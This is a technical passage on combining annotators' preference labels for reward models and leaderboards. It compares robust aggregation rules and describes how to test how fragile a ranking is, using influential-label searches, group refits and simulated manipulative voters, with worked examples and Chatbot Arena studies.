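A median can have a higher variance than an average even when every annotator is honest and none differs systematically. Suppose n annotators score an answer and their scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The variance of the average is σ²/n. In large samples, the variance of the median is 1/(4nd²), where d is the density of scores at the centre. For a normal distribution, d = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is πσ²/(2n). The average's variance is therefore 2/π, or about 64%, of the median's.

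When scores are normally distributed, the median of 100 scores is about as precise as the average of 64. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the 100 scores and averaging the rest is about as precise as averaging 94. The median can be more precise than the average when extreme scores are common. For a double-exponential distribution, for example, the median of 100 scores is about as precise as the average of 200. A majority vote between answers A and B loses nothing compared with averaging the votes, because more than half of the annotators prefer A exactly when A's share of the votes exceeds one half.

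More labels make up for lost precision, but they don't help when the scores are skewed, because the median and the average then converge to different numbers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give the example of a distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x of at least 1. Its average is 1.5 and its median is about 1.26, so a larger sample does not close the gap. They also trained image classifiers on data in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. With no attackers present, the classifiers trained with three median-like rules learned only the two most common of the ten classes.

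The running example is lopsided in the same way. With 35 honest dissenters, the median utility of A is 1 and the average is 0.65.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping as a compromise. It starts with a guess, subtracts the guess from each input, and caps the size of each difference at a set radius. It then adds the average of the capped differences to the guess and repeats. With a radius of 0.5, the estimates for the utilities in the example settle at 0.73 for A and 0.87 for B, so B wins. With a radius below about 0.24, A wins. A developer who sets the radius therefore also decides how much a strong minority preference can count.

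### Preparing for more attackers than there are

Many robust rules require the developer to specify how many bad sources to expect. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, study what happens if that number is wrong. In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals each train a model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. The argument applies to any numbers, including annotators' scores.

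Suppose a rule combines n inputs and the developer has built it to withstand g bad ones. This means that, whichever n − g inputs are honest, the squared error of the output is at most some constant times the variance of the honest inputs, where the error is the distance from the honest average. Let n − g of the inputs be 0 and the other g be 1. The lower bound follows in three steps:

1. The zeros might be the honest inputs. Their variance is zero, which leaves no room for error, so the rule must return exactly 0.
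2. Now suppose that only f inputs are bad, where f is at most g, and that all of them are zeros. The honest inputs are the g ones and the remaining n − f − g zeros, and their average is p = g/(n − f).
3. The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is p². The variance of the honest inputs is p(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

p/(1 − p) = g/(n − f − g).

Any rule built to withstand g bad sources must therefore make an error at least this large in some cases, even if every source is honest. With a hundred honest annotators, the ratio is 0.05 for a rule built to withstand 5 bad ones, 0.25 for 20 and 0.54 for 35. The square roots of these ratios give minimum errors of 0.23, 0.5 and 0.73 standard deviations of the honest scores. Some rules come close to the bound. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result that a trimmed mean, which discards the g highest and g lowest inputs and averages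 the rest, exactly matches the bound when no source is bad.

The running example has the two clusters used in the proof. Even if all hundred annotators report their utilities honestly, a rule built to withstand 35 liars must return the majority's scores, 1 for A and 0.8 for B. It therefore picks A, although B has the higher average.

A plain average makes an equally large error about A in the opposite case, where everyone values A at 1 but 35 people lie and report 0. The average is then 0.65, but the true value is 1. The reports on A are the same in both cases, so protecting against one error means accepting the other.

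Preparing for too few bad sources can be worse, because the error then has no upper limit. Chen and colleagues tested this with 16 clients that used a trimmed mean to train an image classifier together. The table gives the percentage of images the classifier labelled correctly. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10 percent.

| Bad clients the rule is built for | None bad, clients' data very different | None bad, clients' data similar | Four bad, clients' data very different | Four bad, clients' data similar |
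|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When the clients' data are similar, protecting against four attackers loses 2.3 points if there are none and saves 66 points if there are four, so it is worth doing if the chance of such an attack is above 3 percent. When the clients' data are very different, it loses 17 points and saves 45, so the chance must be above 28 percent.

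Unlike model updates, scores and labels limit the damage liars can do. If scores run from 0 to 1, a share ε of liars can move the average by at most ε, whatever they report. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for model training in which some sources have wrong labels but otherwise follow the procedure. If the honest sources differ enough from one another, the plain average has a smaller error bound than leading robust rules, and no rule can beat it by more than a constant factor.

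The advantage that Peng and colleagues prove for the plain average requires honest sources that differ widely from one another. When honest annotators nearly all agree, as in the first section's comparison of ten items, a small group of saboteurs can make Borda, which is also an average, give the wrong result, while majority voting still gives the right one.

### Spam filters that remove honest annotators

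Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested what spam filters do to human labels on subjective questions. They used two datasets in which other researchers had already identified the spammers by other means. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their work. Fleisig and colleagues used three standard methods to score each annotator's reliability from the labels alone, then removed the lowest scorers.

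On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody, however many people it removed, so at least half of those removed were not spammers. On the harmful-language data, two of the methods helped slightly, but only when they removed fewer than a tenth of the annotators. Under every method, removing more people eventually moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing fewer than 5 percent is best.

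The filters failed because they were designed on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A spammer who repeats a common answer agrees with the majority more often than a thoughtful dissenter does.

Only two datasets met the researchers' requirements, and the original spammer labels may contain errors. This is still the evidence closest to preference labelling, and it affects the earlier advice to remove careless answers first. Developers can identify careless answers fairly safely with repeated questions and known-answer checks, but not by assuming that the annotators who disagree most are careless.

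### Honest auditors and honest hospitals

Two studies of other aggregation tasks show what happens when honest sources differ because they have data from different parts of the population. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 auditors who check whether a language model treats two groups equally. Each auditor sends the model private queries and shares only the counts. The auditors estimate the gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions and call the model fair if the gap is at most 5 percentage points.

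In one case the model identified people in healthcare as physicians 42 percent of the time if they were women and 57 percent if they were men. Adding up all the auditors' counts gives this gap exactly. But when the auditors combined their separate rates by taking medians, they wrongly called the model fair in three of 20 runs (15 percent). With a trimmed mean, they did so in four (20 percent). These counts are small, but no auditor was dishonest, so the rules themselves caused the errors. Taking the median of the auditors' own estimates of the gap was worse and gave the wrong verdict in 35 percent of runs.

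Biswas and colleagues propose comparing each auditor's new reports with that auditor's earlier ones. An auditor with unusual data reports consistently, while the simulated attackers keep changing their reports to cancel out the honest ones. With attackers present, the method reduced wrong verdicts on one dataset from 97 percent to 3 percent, compared with 24 percent when using the median.

It can still misjudge honest auditors. When the true gap was 6 points, just outside the limit, it wrongly classified a model as fair in half of the runs without attackers. For preference labels, a consistency check would not penalize an honest minority, but it would also miss a saboteur who always follows the same plan.

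Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, examined which hospitals lose influence when four to six honest hospitals train a medical model together under rules built to withstand one attacker. Median-type rules gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates lay furthest from the others, regardless of size. This was the smallest hospital in the heart-disease data, with 6 percent of the patients, but the largest centre in the skin-lesion data, with 53 percent of the images.

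The skin data show both losses described above. When each centre counted equally, the median gave the largest centre only about 8 percent of the influence, so most of the images had little effect on the model. Weighting the median by the number of images gave that centre complete control, and accuracy at the second-largest centre was then 43 percent, compared with 74 percent under a weighted average.

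Robust rules did not always reduce accuracy. On the heart data, with each hospital counting equally, the median raised average accuracy from 70.9 to 72.8 percent, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6 to 69.8 percent. Centred clipping was within 0.2 points of the plain average on two datasets and 2.5 points higher on the heart data. The models were simple and there were few hospitals, so these figures may not apply to large pools of annotators.

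Malkani also separates the damage an attacker does from the loss of the honest data it would otherwise have supplied. When the largest skin centre attacked, the main robust rules that counted centres equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its honest data were missing, and 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack itself. Wrongly excluding a large honest source can therefore do more damage than letting in an attacker whose influence the rule already limits.

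## Testing an aggregate before it is used

The rules in the previous sections all fail under some conditions, and a developer rarely knows for certain which conditions hold. Developers normally test a classifier on data they kept out of training. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* that rank aggregation has no such test phase because it combines all the comparisons at once. The developer therefore has to add tests that show how far the result depends on a few labels, one group or one assumption.

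### How many annotators would have to switch?

The simplest check is the margin of victory, the smallest number of annotators who would have to change their votes to change the winner. In the running example, each annotator's ranking gives two wins to their first choice and one to their second, so B leads A under Borda, 135 wins to 130. A dissenter who joins the majority gives A two more wins and takes one from B. After one switch B still leads, 134 to 132, but after two A leads, 134 to 133. Under pairwise majority, 16 of the 65 majority annotators would have to join the dissenters before B beat A, 51 to 49.

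The Borda result therefore depends on two annotators in a hundred, and a pool of that size could easily contain two careless ones. The developer can collect more comparisons of A with B, or report A and B as tied. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* recommends ties for this reason. Its method merges items that are too close to separate, which makes the published ranking harder to attack.

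The margin of victory describes the worst case, so it helps to test the aggregate against random errors too. In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) replace every vote with a random ranking close to it and measure how much noise it takes before the original winner wins less than half the time. Copeland winners generally withstood the most noise, followed by Borda winners. In the running example, if each label had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, A would overtake B under Borda about 17 percent of the time, while the majority winner would almost never change.

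### Finding the smallest influential set

In a real dataset, people label different pairs and every label affects every score, so a developer can't count the decisive votes by hand. Refitting the scores without each possible subset of labels is also impractical. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that dropping each possible set of four points from a dataset of 400 would take over a billion refits, or 33 years at one per second.

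They avoid this by giving each label a weight, which is 1 if the label counts and 0 if the developer drops it. Calculus shows how the fitted scores would respond to a small change in one weight, and the method assumes that the response continues in a straight line until the weight reaches 0. For a Bradley–Terry fit, the rate of change is

∂r/∂wₙ = H⁻¹xₙ(1 − pₙ), where H = Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)xₙxₙᵀ.

Here r is the list of scores, with one score fixed at 0, and pₙ is the fitted probability of the choice that label n records. The vector xₙ has a 1 for the winner, a −1 for the loser and 0 for everything else. The factor 1 − pₙ is the label's surprise, and the matrix H measures how firmly the whole dataset holds the scores in place. The search then works as follows:

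1. Fit the model once and compute H.
2. For each label, calculate how much it contributes to the leader's margin over a chosen rival.
3. Sort the labels by this contribution and add up the largest until their total exceeds the margin.
4. Drop those labels and refit once, to check that the order really changes.
5. If it does not, try the next closest rival.

In the running example, B's fitted lead over A is 0.078. The table shows how dropping one label of each kind would change it.

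| Label | Number in the dataset | Predicted change in B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 35 | −0.015 |
| C over A | 35 | −0.012 |
| B over C | 100 | −0.003 |
| A over C | 65 | +0.003 |
| A over B | 65 | +0.016 |

Since 0.078/0.015 is a little over 5, the method predicts that dropping six labels for B over A will put A first. Refitting confirms this. A and B tie exactly after five labels are dropped, and A leads after six, or 2 percent of all labels.

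When the concern is a group of people, it is more useful to apply the same table to whole annotators, which requires annotator identifiers. One dissenter's three labels together contribute 0.030 to B's lead, so the method correctly predicts that removing three dissenters will change the winner.

The final refit rules out false alarms, but the search can still miss a fragile result because some labels matter only in combination. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) documents such failures in linear models. A slower search that refits after each dropped label can catch some of these results. The straight-line approximation works best for small sets, as *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) notes, and those are the sets a developer most wants to find.

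### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied this search to public leaderboards and two sports. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare anonymous answers from two language models, dropping two of 57,477 votes (0.003 percent) changed the top model from one preview version of GPT-4 to another.

| Dataset | Who judged | Votes or games dropped | Share of the data |
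|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 2.7% |

In both of the decisive votes, the voter preferred a much weaker model's answer to one from GPT-4. One prompt asked how to package Python code, and the other asked for C++ projects for a student's CV. A later model, GPT-5.1, rated the GPT-4 answer as clearly better both times. Such votes have a large influence because the fitted model gives them such a low probability. The voters may have been careless, or they may have wanted a simpler answer.

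MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model leaderboards. Its 80 questions were designed to separate strong models from weak ones, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that both features help. The version judged by a language model was also fairly robust, so expert annotators can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the top model is less likely to have a close rival.

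Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed the top model on the same Chatbot Arena data by dropping five votes or reversing three. For WebDev Arena, they needed to drop 179 votes, compared with 18 in the earlier study, but to reverse only 12. The results clearly depend on details of the fit and the search, and each study's figure is only an upper limit on the smallest number of votes that would change the top model under its own fit.

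### Honest voters can produce the same fragility

A near tie at the top is enough to make a leaderboard fragile. Suppose 10,000 honest voters choose at random between two equally good models. One model will lead by about 80 votes on average, so dropping 80 of its votes (0.8 percent of the total) removes the lead. With a million voters, the average lead is about 800 votes, or 0.08 percent, so by this measure a true tie looks more fragile with more data. But if one model really wins 52 percent of the votes, its lead stays at about 4 percent however many people vote.

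Broderick and colleagues show more generally that this sensitivity arises when the signal is weak relative to the noise, and can occur even when the statistical model is exactly right. The leaderboard results fit this explanation. When Huang and colleagues removed every comparison involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, changing the leader required dropping 38 votes instead of two. Removing the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63, which is still only 0.1 percent.

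Dropping votes at random is a useful comparison. On Chatbot Arena, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials that each dropped a random 1 percent of votes. In the other eight datasets, the leader kept its place in every trial. Ordinary confidence intervals help reveal ties, but they don't replace the search. Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking that treats models with overlapping intervals as tied, and dropping 29 votes changed which models shared first place.

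When a small set of labels decides the result, the developer should read those labels and check whether they come from the same few people. Deleting labels merely because they were decisive would amount to choosing the winner. Broderick and colleagues advise keeping a fragile result but being more cautious about applying it elsewhere. That means reporting a tie on a leaderboard, or collecting more labels for a reward model before training enlarges a tiny score gap.

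### Refitting without each group

A result can stay the same when any few labels are removed and still depend on the labels from one language, recruiter or topic. To check for this, the developer leaves out each of these groups in turn, refits, and records whether the winner changes and how far other items move.

*DashArena* (2026), a leaderboard for models that build data dashboards, is an example of a stable ranking. Leaving out any one topic changed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs of models, and no model moved more than two places. Two other ways of scoring the models gave the same order as the Bradley–Terry fit. These checks show that the ranking depends little on any one topic, but a language model supplied the labels, so they don't test the effect of differences between human annotators.

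Removing a larger group tends to have a larger effect, so the developer should also remove random sets of annotators of the same size for comparison. Suppose 20 of the 35 dissenters in the running example came through one recruiter. Removing them makes A win under Borda, but removing 20 annotators at random also makes A win about one time in five, so part of the effect comes from how close the race is. If removing a group has a much larger effect than removing random sets, the developer should investigate why its members differ before deciding how much weight to give them.

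A developer should run the same test on the items being compared, since leaving out C changes the Borda winner in the running example. Oyarhoseini and colleagues did this on Chatbot Arena by removing the most influential model, which appeared in 6 percent of comparisons. The ranks of 28 other models changed, one of them by ten places. A developer who sees such a shift should compare the leading items with each other directly.

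### Measuring agreement within each group

Overall accuracy can favour a rule that serves one group badly. In the running example, the majority's ranking agrees with more labels overall than the Borda ranking (B over A over C) does. But the majority's ranking agrees with only a third of the minority's labels, while the Borda ranking agrees with two thirds of each group's labels.

The developer should compute these figures on prompts not used in the fit. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) show why agreement by group matters and how easy it is to overstate. They fitted separate rankings to Arena votes in different languages. Grok-4 ranked among the top five models overall but last of 52 on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages alone. The overall ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70 percent chance in only about a tenth of votes, and the language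 rankings did much better.

However, they scored each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. With so few votes, a ranking can fit chance patterns. Random groups of votes produced smaller differences in scores, so language probably does matter, but measuring how much requires held-out votes. The data also lack voter identities, so the groups consist of votes rather than people.

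Each group needs enough held-out labels to give a reliable estimate of how often the reward model agrees with it. With 100 labels and agreement of about 67 percent, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, and wider if a few people supplied most of the labels. The developer should also measure how often the group's members agree with each other. If they agree 95 percent of the time but the reward model matches them only 40 percent of the time, the model usually favors the response they reject. If the members barely agree among themselves, their labels are noisy or the group is divided, and a different aggregation rule won't fix either problem.

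### Adding simulated attackers

As Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, someone who wants to manipulate a ranking usually can't alter comparisons that the developer has already collected. They can add new ones, though, so the test should add annotators. The developer fits the aggregate, adds simulated annotators who vote for the reverse of its ranking, and increases their number until the winner changes.

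In the running example, adding six reverse voters (5.7 percent of the enlarged pool) changes the Borda winner. Changing the majority winner takes 31, or 24 percent. The developer should also test the saboteur's ranking described earlier, here A over C over B, because just three annotators who submit it can change the Borda winner.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, ran a similar test by replacing real votes in Chatbot Arena data. When random votes made up 10 percent of the data, two of the three models they tracked moved five places. When votes favouring Mistral-7B made up the same share, it rose from 36th to 29th. When only 1 percent of votes were replaced to favour a chosen model, one of the favoured models fell two places, presumably by chance, so a developer should repeat each simulation many times.

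If the pipeline filters or reweights annotators, the simulation has to include that step, and the developer should count the real annotators the filter removes along with the fake ones. The result is bad if the share of attackers needed to change the winner could plausibly get past the identity checks. Stricter checks, a cap on each person's influence or a different rule can raise that share.

### Varying the assumed contamination share

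A developer whose rule assumes a certain number of bad annotators should rerun it for every plausible number. The table shows the results for the running example, using the trimmed mean described earlier and taking the utilities from the honest reading as scores.

| Assumed bad annotators | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.87 | B |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.86 | B |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.85 | B |
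| 30 | 0.88 | 0.83 | A |
| 35 | 1 | 0.8 | A |

The winner changes when the assumed number of bad annotators reaches 28. If other evidence limits that number to ten, the developer can choose B without knowing it exactly. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 35, the winner depends on which number is assumed, and the developer needs outside evidence such as trusted judgments.

### Looking for reversed unanimous preferences

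A reward model that scores answers from shared features can reverse a preference that everyone holds, as in the earlier example with six answers. To check for this, the developer lists the comparisons on which all annotators agree and tests whether the reward model scores the preferred answer higher.

Three labels per comparison are too few to establish consensus. If annotators are evenly split, three of them will still agree a quarter of the time, so the list will contain many pairs without consensus. Ten will all agree by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time, but requiring all ten to agree is too strict if annotators make mistakes. With a 5 percent error rate, a unanimous preference will get ten matching labels only 60 percent of the time, and at least nine 91 percent of the time. Nine out of ten is therefore a reasonable threshold, since an evenly split population reaches it only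 about 2 percent of the time.

One reversal may be a labeling error, so the developer should collect fresh labels on that pair. If they show the same preference, adding the pair to the training data may correct that case. But several reversals of the same kind suggest that the model lacks a feature people care about. The developer should then change the model and repeat the check on new pairs, because the old ones can no longer show whether the problem is fixed.
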